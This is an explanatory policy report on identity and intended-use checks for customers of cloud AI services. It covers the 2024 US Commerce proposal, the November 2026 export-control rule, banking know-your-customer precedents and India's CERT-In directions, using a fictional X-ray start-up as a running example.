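# Identity and intended-use declarations by customers of cloud AI services

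## What cloud AI customers are asked to declare, and how a declaration can be checked

Companies that rent out AI chips or run AI models for others over the internet increasingly ask customers who they are and what they plan to do. Some of these questions come from a company's own terms of service and some come from governments. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, as they are usually called, require a seller to establish who its customer is, and often who owns the customer and what the service is for. Banks have worked under such rules for decades, and most proposals for cloud companies borrow from them.

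Governments want these duties for three reasons. The oldest is to trace cyberattacks. Attackers abroad rent American servers, and an investigator who follows an attack back to a rented machine needs to know who rented it. The law firm Akin (2024) dates the US effort to an executive order of January 2021, which responded to foreign use of US cloud services for data theft and espionage. The second reason is to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of its advanced chips to China and some other countries, but a company there can use the same chips remotely in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued a rule in November 2026 to prevent this. The third reason is that AI models may help someone attack a computer network or design a biological weapon. Egan and Heim (2023) argued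 for customer checks partly for this reason in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

Each purpose requires a different fact. The investigator needs a name, the export-control office needs to know where the customer's parent company is based, and anyone worried about weapons needs to know what the customer is actually doing. How much of this a provider can find out depends heavily on what it sells.

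### Three forms of access

The most basic cloud product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processors, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used providers' privacy policies and conversations with the companies to work out what an IaaS provider knows about its customers. It holds a name, a billing address, card details and internet addresses, much of which a customer can fake. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, which is very hard to fake because the bill depends on it. Providers also record power draw and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably slow the work down.

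The provider does not normally have the customer's code, data or training settings. Cloud companies design their services this way, and some sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides the customer's data even from the machine's owner. So a provider that rents out chips can tell how much computing a customer did and roughly what type it was, but very little about its subject. For example, training a model on chest X-rays could look much the same to the provider as training one on harmful material.

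A customer can instead use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. The prompts and answers then pass through the provider's systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include both prompts and responses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that all four large vendors it examined meter each request and tie it to an authenticated account. Ansari distinguishes this from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A valid account key shows which account a request came from, but not who used the key. Ansari also notes that customer checks were developed for a few large, identifiable customers committing to long jobs, and are less suited to a stream of small requests, which software often generates.

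AI providers also can't always see how their hosted models are used. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its logs, an arrangement called zero data retention, and those customers are then responsible for their own users' conduct. Many API customers build products on the model, so the account holder may not know the person typing. When a customer uses Claude models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the stored prompts stay with Amazon or Google, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

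Reviewing requests one at a time may also miss misuse that becomes apparent only across several requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. For this reason, the company has required 30 days of data storage for its most capable models since June 2026, although its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for some business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) raises the same concern but describes a different remedy, in which software examines related requests together and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

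The third form of access is the consumer app, such as ChatGPT or Claude on a phone. Anthropic already stores what its app users type and the responses they receive. According to Ansari, Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined cases. A provider probably learns more about an individual through an app than through either of the other forms of access, but it still can't tell whether the account holder is typing or what anyone does with an answer outside the app.

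### Four kinds of declaration

Egan and Heim list what a chip-rental company might ask a large customer for. Most items concern identity: the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number. Others concern nationality or location, such as the citizenship of key people and where they live. The list also includes the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury definition, which covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent of the ownership. The last item is intended use, for which they suggest a high-level overview of the purpose of the computing.

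A cloud customer can be located in one country and owned from another, and these are the cases that matter for export control. For example, a firm in Singapore with a Singaporean director may belong to a parent in Beijing. The November 2026 US rule therefore covers the headquarters of both the customer and its ultimate parent, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even knowing both headquarters may not show who gets the computing, because an intermediary can rent chips on someone else's behalf. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) includes the questions of who signs the contract and who ultimately benefits from the work.

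Intended use is harder to check than identity, location or ownership, which somebody other than the customer usually has on file. No registry holds it because it concerns the future, and a customer who answers truthfully at sign-up can have a different plan a month later. Egan and Heim concede that planned use is "difficult to verify in practice", partly because training a model and running a finished one both use the chips heavily. Vague wording makes checking harder still, because many activities fit under "research". OpenAI lists threats disguised as routine research among the things it has to detect.

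A mismatch does not prove that anyone lied either, since honest companies often change their plans. One response is to make a change of use trigger a new duty. Under the US rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can need a fresh authorisation if the data centre starts using them to serve restricted companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

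### Five ways to check, from weakest to strongest

A fictional start-up, Tarn Imaging, wants to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. It declares that it is a British company owned by its two founders and a venture fund, and that it will train a model to read chest X-rays. The US rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power, to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this is about 750 H100s. If Tarn secretly had a Chinese parent, its order alone would exceed the threshold.

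1. The bare statement. Tarn fills in a form and the provider files it. Nobody has checked anything. The form still has some value, because a false answer can be a breach of contract, and because every later comparison needs a statement to compare with.

2. An identity document with a live selfie. One of Tarn's founders photographs a passport and then looks into a phone camera while software compares the two faces. The provider now has good reason to think that the person on the passport opened the account. It has learned nothing about who is paying for the chips or what they are for. Access can also change hands afterwards. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company describes misuse that ran on credentials stolen from business customers, and a check at sign-up would have found nothing wrong with those accounts.

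3. The third-party record, meaning information about Tarn from someone other than Tarn. The provider looks the company up in the British companies register and asks its bank to confirm who holds the account. Egan and Heim expect ownership details to be easy to get, since companies already give them to their banks. But shell companies have caused trouble for the financial regulators who rely on the same details. For high-risk customers, Heim and colleagues point to a practice from finance called enhanced due diligence, which can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on the owners.

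4. Comparison with observed use, that is, with the provider's own records of what Tarn did. Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure for this. The provider collects examples of how different jobs look on its machines and sets thresholds, or trains a classifier, to tell them apart. It then takes the customer's declaration, runs the classifier on the customer's actual workload and follows up where the result is unclear. Large training runs tend to keep many chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. If Tarn's chips spend the month exchanging data with thousands of outside users, the provider has something to ask about.

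5. Inspection. With Tarn's agreement, or under a legal power, an engineer opens the code and the training data and finds X-rays or finds something else. Heim and colleagues judge that nobody can currently verify this kind of detail without direct sight of the code or data. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret. An inspector can also go to the provider instead of the customer: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators examine cloud companies' KYC records, usage logs and system settings.

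A provider can use the bill to make a cruder but more robust version of the fourth check. Tarn's order comes to 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the whole rental allows roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25. Whatever Tarn declared, it could not have trained such a model from scratch on these chips in a month. Even 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed, would leave it at about half the threshold. But Tarn might have rented another 3,000 chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues want providers to standardise their reports so that developers can't escape a rule by splitting a job between companies.

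The ranking holds best for intended use. For ownership, a register extract is better evidence than any amount of traffic data, and an engineer could read every line of Tarn's code without learning who is behind the venture fund. The type of access also matters. If Tarn had called a hosted model, the fourth check would have revealed much more, because the provider could have compared the declaration with the prompts.

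Stronger checks also cost more and reveal more about customers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide which customers are risky before knowing much about them.

### Two kinds of error

An error in a check can lead a provider to refuse or cut off someone who is entitled to the service (wrongful exclusion), or to accept a false declaration or an ineligible customer (a missed violation).

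Suppose the provider worries about hidden foreign parent companies and refuses any company that cannot name the person behind every share. It would turn away Tarn, which is honest but has a venture fund that won't disclose its investors, along with a front company backed by the same sort of fund. Without the requirement, it would accept both. The provider can't tell the two apart on the evidence it has, so making the requirement stricter or looser reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The US rule leans towards strictness. National Law Review reports that if a foreign data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, the chip exporter must treat the gap as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead.

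Automated comparison has the same problem. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate could be too high for a workload classifier in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers can also be wrongly excluded without being suspected of anything. For example, a founder whose passport is away for renewal fails the second check even if the company is honest.

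Better evidence and human review can reduce both errors at once, though both take time and money. If the venture fund gave its investors' names to the provider in confidence, for example, Tarn would get its chips and the front company might not. Anthropic observes that a person who reviews an automated flag can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

Another, easier way to reduce wrongful exclusions is to narrow what counts as a violation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60 percent fewer harmless requests than before, in part because the company now allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write attacks that exploit them. Part of the improvement therefore came from changing the rule, and someone who thought the old rule was right would count that part as new missed violations.

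## The 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the order, officials struggled to get information through legal process about servers rented by foreign attackers before the attackers moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers, which buy American capacity and rent it out again, made the attackers even harder to find.

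The Commerce Department took three years to propose the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department asked the public for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It had still proposed nothing by October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. That order added two duties to the unfinished rule. Cloud companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check customers' identities too. The Bureau published the full proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024.

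The two orders are awkward to combine because they call for systems of very different scope. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a system meant to catch hackers has to cover almost every customer. A system aimed at companies training large models can ignore almost all customers, because that training takes thousands of expensive chips.

### Who counted as a foreign customer

The proposal applied to any American person or company that offered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including American resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It set no minimum size and included free trials. Commerce also read the definition as covering some services that few people would think of as computer rental, such as networks that store copies of websites close to their readers. A student in Lisbon renting a small server for a personal website would have counted as a foreign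 customer, as would a foreign AI company renting 10,000 chips.

The proposal probably didn't cover hosted models. Its definition of covered services required that customers be able to run software of their own choosing, which someone sending prompts to a model can't do. But in one sentence of its explanation, Commerce extended the definition to all services in which a customer contracts for access to hardware it doesn't control, and it asked for comments on which services should count.

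The proposal exempted American customers, so providers would first have had to establish whether each new customer, and every beneficial owner of that customer, was a US person. This category included anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. Commerce explained that providers would not have to verify the identity of American customers, but the text of the rule would require "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be one. The due diligence requirement matters more, because a foreign attacker would have an obvious reason to claim to be American. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, concluded in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand documents or other information from their American users.

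### The customer identification programme

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification programme that sets out how it collects and checks customers' identities and stores the results. Providers could design their programmes to suit their size and the risks of what they sell, as long as they met minimum requirements.

Tarn Imaging, the fictional British start-up that wants 1,000 chips to study X-rays, would be a foreign customer of an American provider. Before opening an account, it would give its name, its main business address, the country whose laws it was formed under, its beneficial owners, its payment details, an email address and a telephone number. It would also say where it planned to use the service from. The provider would log the IP address, date and time of each visit to the account. Order 13984 had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce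 dropped them after public feedback because it considered checking them burdensome and unnecessary.

The proposal's minimum list doesn't include intended use, so nobody would have asked Tarn what the chips were for. India's rules for cloud companies do include it. The omission makes sense for a rule whose first purpose was to trace attackers, who were unlikely to declare an attack. But it means the identity half of the proposal gives a provider no declaration to compare with what the customer later does.

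Under the proposal, which used the Treasury's test, a beneficial owner was an individual with substantial control of a customer or at least a 25 percent share. Suppose Tarn's venture fund held 30 percent of the company for ten equal investors. Each would have 3 percent, too little to count by share alone. The fund's manager might count, depending on the meaning of "substantial control", on which Commerce invited comments. The fund could therefore probably have kept most of its investors private, whether or not it was honest.

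The provider could verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods or both, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer really was. It would have to set out in its programme when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do with an account while checks continued, and when it would close an account after the checks failed. It would also have to offer some form of redress to legitimate customers who failed the checks. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

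#### Resellers and reports to Commerce

A foreign reseller would have to run its own programme to the same standard. The American provider would be responsible for this and would have to give Commerce a copy of the reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller was ignoring the rules and had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. An American reseller would itself count as a provider but could adopt the programme of the company it bought from.

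Every year, each provider would certify to Commerce that its programme met the rules and took account of new threats. On the accompanying form, it would give its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and the tools it used to detect malicious activity. It would also give the number of foreign accounts whose owners it hadn't managed to identify, and the date it would close them. Providers would count how often they failed to verify a customer and record how each case ended.

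These counts could have been the most useful product of the exercise. If most of the customers who failed the identity check had later turned out to be genuine, Commerce would have had a rough measure of how often it wrongly excluded people. Commerce would have learned much less about missed violations, because a customer with a convincing false identity would have been counted as passing.

#### Exemptions, special measures and penalties

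A provider could be exempted from the identification programme by showing Commerce that it had a good system for detecting abuse. The system had to list and check for warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and senior management had to approve and oversee it. Commerce would also consider whether the provider voluntarily helped the police and shared data with other providers through a consortium. The exemption would in effect let providers monitor use instead of checking identity. Monitoring may well be better for catching hackers, since someone using a stolen login may still behave strangely. Some of the 2021 commenters had opposed any exemptions because they believed these would defeat the purpose of the order.

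The proposal's harshest provisions were its "special measures". If Commerce found that a foreign person had a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of selling them to attackers, it could prohibit that person's accounts or set conditions on them. It could do the same to accounts across a whole country if a significant number of people there did either. Commerce would first have to weigh the harm to legitimate business, and a measure would lapse after a year unless renewed. A country-wide ban would still exclude honest customers who had passed every check.

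Penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Most of the listed violations are ones a provider might commit, such as having no programme or failing to file a report. But the list also includes giving Commerce false information "indirectly through any other person", which might cover a customer whose lie ended up in a provider's report.

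### Reporting the training of large models

The second half of the proposal, from Order 14110, came closer to requiring information about what a customer was doing. A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed many such capabilities, from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation. A good general-purpose language model can do several of them, so the definition depended heavily on a technical threshold, which the proposal left to later rules. Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations on a computing cluster above a certain size and speed.

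Tarn's month on 1,000 H100s comes to at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a fortieth of 10^26. A customer would need about 39,000 H100s running at full speed to reach 10^26 operations in a month, and perhaps twice as many in practice. Very few customers place orders that large, and a provider would almost certainly notice one.

The duty applied when the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction. Commerce took its definition from the export-control regulations, under which a provider has knowledge if it is certain of something or aware of a high probability that it is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the provider consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided them. So a company that rented 80,000 chips to a foreign AI developer could not avoid the duty by never asking what they were for.

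Commerce gave four examples of how the reporting duty would apply. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the third, a model falls below the cut-off when training begins but turns out to be more capable than expected, and the duty starts at that point. In the last, the American company that trains the model is responsible for reporting, even if someone else owns the building where the machines are housed.

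A report was due within 15 days. It had to include:

- the customer's identity, ultimate owner, payment details and internet addresses
- an estimate of the number of operations, and the expected start and end dates
- the training practices, including which AI chips did most of the work
- the security of the trained model, including any break-ins or insider incidents in the past four years that exposed a model's weights, the numbers that make it work

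Someone at the provider would have to certify that all this was true, correct and complete. The provider could work out the number of operations, the dates and the chips from its own bills. It would presumably have to rely on the customer's account of past break-ins. None of the items covers the model's purpose, and the order itself had required only the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

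### What it would cost, and who objected

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. For the low estimate, it assumed a core group of 25 cloud companies selling directly to customers. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, although it thought that most of them probably didn't sell cloud services. Nearly all of those resellers had fewer than 500 employees. Commerce could not count the foreign resellers because providers keep that information secret.

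Even the high figure may be too low. Commerce assumed that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the identity and make the record. At that rate, a provider that signed up a million foreign customers would need about 333,000 hours. Commerce estimated that the whole industry would need 245,229 hours to learn about the rule, develop programmes and put them into effect. It seems to have assumed either that software would greatly reduce the time per customer or that there would be rather few foreign customers. Commerce said that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits.

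In the proposal, Commerce responded to the comments of 2021, some more fully than others. Several commenters had asked for flexibility, and Commerce proposed letting providers design their own programmes. Others argued that including foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the order, and Commerce left them out. Companies warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds, and Commerce promised to consider competitive harm before using them. Some commenters thought the rule wouldn't work, because skilled attackers know how to get past identity checks. Commerce recorded this objection and described its checks, but didn't explain how they would stop such attackers.

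The 2024 comments raised new problems. CDT argued that the training reports conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may tell the government about their users. Under the act, officials need a subpoena or other legal process to get details such as a subscriber's telephone number or card number. The proposal would have required providers to hand over these details without being asked whenever they learned of a covered training run. CDT wanted Commerce to drop the requirement, limit it to companies the act doesn't cover, or explain how it fitted with the act. CDT also objected to how much data would be collected and how long it would be kept, which it thought might break European privacy law.

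In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, accepted the proposal's goal but expected the measures to fail because of several deficiencies. These objections have had no official reply, because agencies usually answer such comments when they publish the final rule, and no final rule has been published.

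The Stored Communications Act objection looks like the most serious of these, since a regulation can't override a statute. It applies mainly to the automatic reports. A provider could still check customers' identities and keep the records until an investigator subpoenaed them, which is roughly what Order 13984 set out to achieve.

### Fewer customers, or more duties for the provider

Egan and Heim had already proposed a much narrower scheme in 2023, though it was not limited to foreigners. Only customers who wanted very large amounts of computing would have to identify themselves. The threshold would initially be about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The scheme would therefore have covered only a handful of models, made by companies that could easily afford to comply. Providers would track each customer's total computing use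 and begin the checks before it passed the threshold.

Egan and Heim's proposal is clearly better targeted at monitoring AI development than Commerce's identity checks. It would do nothing about a hacker with a rented server, and they acknowledge that some dangerous models need little computing power. They also expect the threshold to need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with less computing power.

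When a threshold is public, people also know how to stay under it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Customers could similarly split an AI project between cloud companies. Egan and Heim would like providers to share information, but competition law may limit what rival companies can tell each other. Commerce's data-sharing consortium would have begun to address this problem, though it was meant to catch cyberattacks and joining was voluntary.

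In 2024, Heim and colleagues started from Order 14110 and asked what else cloud companies could do. They described four roles for these companies: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say and enforcing the rules. They saw the US government as beginning with record keeping. They would extend that to American customers who use the most computing, then add verification and enforcement.

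A provider could enforce the rules by refusing to train a model above some threshold until the developer shows that it has notified the government or obtained a licence. It could also slow a job down while officials look into it, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues compare this with airlines, which governments already require to check passengers' identities and turn some away. A provider can easily cut off an account because it controls the machines, but it currently can't cut off one particular model unless it can see the customer's code or data.

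They also insist on keeping verification and enforcement separate. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence it could not have gathered itself, and a violation it discovers might warrant something milder than a ban. This separation seems right, and it matters more as the powers grow, because a mistaken refusal can stop a company's work, while a customer may never notice a mistaken record that is only kept on file.

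The wider role also raises a problem of incentives, because several of the biggest cloud companies develop frontier models themselves or have close partnerships with companies that do. Heim and colleagues say an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. In Commerce's proposal, a customer was someone who had a contract with a provider, and an American company training its own model on its own chips would have had nothing to report.

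### How well the banking model works

Commerce based much of the proposal on banking rules. Since 2003, US banks have had to run customer identification programmes under a rule that also uses "reasonable belief" as its standard. The bank rule is stricter in some ways than the proposal, which would have left cloud companies with less evidence about customers they never meet. Banks must collect an identification number, and a date of birth for individuals, and keep the identifying information for five years after an account closes.

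The history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that rules of this kind do little until regulators enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that regulators failed to enforce the Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022. The US figure is more than 200 times Commerce's highest cost estimate for the cloud rule, but it covers far more firms and much more than identity checks. The estimate came from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it does not measure how much crime the spending prevented.

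Better evidence on whether businesses ask for identification when they should comes from a related trade. Company-formation agents set up companies for clients, and international standards say they should establish who those clients are. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company discreetly. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 agents in 182 countries, varying the wording at random. Some emails seemed to come from an ordinary client, while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), they reported that 48 percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all.

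Telling the agents about the rules did not make them more likely to comply. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them much less likely to ask for certified documents. Agents in tax havens followed the standards more often than agents in rich countries such as Britain and the United States.

These results don't carry over directly to cloud companies. The email exchanges ended before any company was set up, so some agents may have asked for documents later, and those who never replied may have been suspicious. American agents also had no federal duty to ask at the time. The experiment shows what happens when a business is supposed to ask but faces no real penalty for failing to, whereas Commerce's proposal included severe penalties. Still, cloud companies, like the agents, sell at a distance and earn their money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. Commerce would have had to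 check what providers actually did, perhaps with test customers like those in the experiment, instead of relying on a written programme and an annual certificate.

From 2018, US banks had to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opened a new account. The US Treasury relaxed this rule in February 2026. A bank now has to do this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank has reason to doubt the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures call for a new check. But President Trump has directed the Treasury, in Executive Order 14406, to propose stronger customer checks. These would include making sure that banks can ask about immigration status where it bears on the risk of crime, according to Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026).

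The cloud proposal was already close to the relaxed version. It asked providers to recheck customer information periodically, at intervals they would choose according to risk, and to require customers to report any new owners. This spares honest customers a lot of repetition, but between checks the provider depends on customers to report changes.

A provider also needs records to check a customer's ownership claims against. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal duty on companies to report their owners, due to begin in January 2024, would help with shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this duty. A foreign buyer can form a company in Delaware, open a cloud account in its name and say that all its owners are American. The provider would have no federal register of owners to check that claim against.

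### Where the proposal stands

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the reports on large-model training and most of the legal basis for the duties on foreign resellers. Order 13984, which he had issued in his first term, remained in force. Commerce could therefore still finish the main identification programme, the exemptions and the special measures. It might also keep some of the reseller duties, because Order 13984 mentions people who sublet cloud services from someone else.

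The Department of Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized its 2024 proposed rule by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A proposed rule isn't binding, so American cloud companies have no duty under this one to identify their foreign customers.

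Commerce has since turned to its export-control powers. Its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad uses the same broad definition of "knowledge", according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

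## Indian and Chinese rules on identifying cloud and AI customers

India has a binding rule that resembles the unfinished American one and also makes cloud companies record what each customer wants the service for. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyberattacks, issued it on 28 April 2022. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) gives a reason much like the one behind the American order of 2021, that service providers sometimes lacked the information investigators needed or couldn't readily produce it. China's rules on AI services also require companies to identify their users, but not to ask about their purpose.

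### What Indian providers must record

The customer-record duty applies to data centres, cloud companies, firms that rent out virtual servers, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN passes a customer's traffic through another computer, so that websites see that computer's address instead of the customer's. For each customer, Indian or foreign, these companies must record:

- a validated name
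- the dates of hire
- the IP addresses the customer was given or used
- the email address, IP address and time recorded at sign-up
- the "purpose for hiring services"
- a validated address and contact numbers
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

They must keep this information for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two years in the US proposal. They must also keep system logs for a rolling 180 days.

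CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, published in May 2022, explains "ownership pattern" narrowly, as the type of customer, such as an individual, partnership or company, with brief details of the key managers. Tarn Imaging, the fictional X-ray start-up, could say that it was a private company and name its two founders. It would not have to mention its venture fund, whereas the US proposal would have required information about anyone with a 25 percent share.

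A company that rents out AI chips in India clearly has to keep these records, but it isn't clear whether a company that only offers a hosted model does, because neither document defines "cloud service provider".

### Validating a name and recording a purpose

The directions require all seven items to be accurate, but they use the word "validated" only for names, addresses and contact numbers, and they don't explain how to validate these. An annex lists acceptable identity documents, including passports, driving licences and proof of an Aadhaar number (India's national identity number), but the directions refer to it only in a separate paragraph on cryptocurrency businesses. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan pointed out the lack of a validation method in *Analyzing the new CERT-In directions*, and the 44 questions and answers in the May FAQs don't provide one.

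Providers have therefore had to choose their own methods. E2E Networks, an Indian company that rents out AI chips, describes its method in *Customer validation*. An Indian customer enters an Aadhaar number and then a code sent to the phone linked to it, or submits another identity document with a selfie. A foreign customer needs an identity document and a matching selfie. An Indian organisation can instead give its tax registration number and make a payment of any size. One validation covers the whole account, and colleagues who join by invitation usually don't need their own.

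So in practice a validated name means that one real person, or one registered organisation, stood behind the account when it opened.

There is no equivalent method for checking purpose. The directions don't require providers to validate it, and the May FAQs don't explain how specific the answer should be, what evidence would support it or what to do if it changes. E2E's page doesn't describe a check of purpose either. Tarn could write "training a model to read chest X-rays", but a customer training something else could write the same. A provider could presumably also accept "business use" as an answer.

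Because of American export controls, E2E also asks whether the customer or its parent company is registered in a restricted country. A customer who answers yes must send an export licence letter and wait for approval, while one who answers no continues with the sign-up. A customer from a restricted country can therefore avoid the delay by lying, unless a later check detects it.

### Who can demand the records

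CERT-In can order a provider to hand over information to respond to or prevent cyber incidents. It can set the deadline and the format, "up to and including near real-time". According to the FAQs, a request for logs must come from an officer of at least Deputy Secretary rank. In Hindustan Times' *MeitY warns VPNs, intermediaries over access to banned betting sites*, an official at the IT ministry (MeitY) cites separate provisions that let other authorised agencies demand information to verify identities and investigate offences.

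A provider that fails to comply risks a fine, up to a year in prison for those responsible, or both. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) show that the maximum fine rose from 100,000 rupees to 10 million on 30 November 2023. The new maximum is about $116,000, using the conversion in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Mandal and Rishikaa, 2025). The law that raised the fine also removed prison terms for several other offences, including an online intermediary's failure to preserve records, but kept the prison term for defying CERT-In.

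According to the FAQs, the government will use this power reasonably and only when non-compliance is deliberate. This protects a provider whose customer lied. The directions put no duty on the customer, so someone who declares a false purpose doesn't violate them, though they may breach the contract and break other laws.

### What happened after the directions

The directions were due to take effect 60 days after they were issued. Just before the deadline, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small and medium-sized businesses until 25 September 2022 to comply with all of the directions. Larger cloud, data-centre and VPN companies got the same extension only for validating customers' names, addresses and contact numbers. For about three months, a large cloud company therefore had to record what customers intended to use its services for,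 but did not yet have to validate these details. MeitY's *CERT-In extends timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) presented the delay as time to build the necessary systems and announced a second set of FAQs.

CERT-In also exempted VPNs that companies run for their own staff. The commercial VPN providers still covered had the strongest objection, because many sell privacy and promise to keep no logs. Proton VPN said it had "no intention of complying with this invasive mass surveillance law". The Indian Express' *Government looks at stricter rules for VPN providers* (2026) reports that Proton, NordVPN, ExpressVPN and Surfshark all removed their servers from India and began routing Indian traffic through Singapore. They kept their Indian customers. According to NDTV's *Appoint Compliance Officials*, ExpressVPN replaced its Indian machines with "virtual" Indian locations,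 which run on servers abroad.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, asked CERT-In to withdraw the directions. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) quotes the group's complaint that the directions were vague and undermined privacy and security. Requiring providers to hold names, telephone numbers and IP addresses for years can weaken security because it gives thieves more data to steal.

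The government replied in the FAQs that the directions don't affect the right to privacy, because CERT-In would ask for information case by case after an incident and not as a standing arrangement, and that providers already had a duty to protect customers' data. This assurance about how CERT-In would request information would be stronger in the directions themselves, which allow near-real-time demands, than in FAQs that are by their own terms "not a legal document". On what a provider should do when its logs contain data protected by European law, the government says in the FAQs only that existing confidentiality requirements haven't changed.

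By July 2026 officials were admitting that the rule had failed with VPNs. One told The Indian Express that the companies had "simply refused to comply" and that India needed a full law. The government was considering making VPN providers open Indian offices and appoint compliance officers, with possible jail terms for local employees. Its main worry had become people using VPNs to reach content it had blocked. It issued more than 24,000 blocking orders in 2025, twice as many as the year before.

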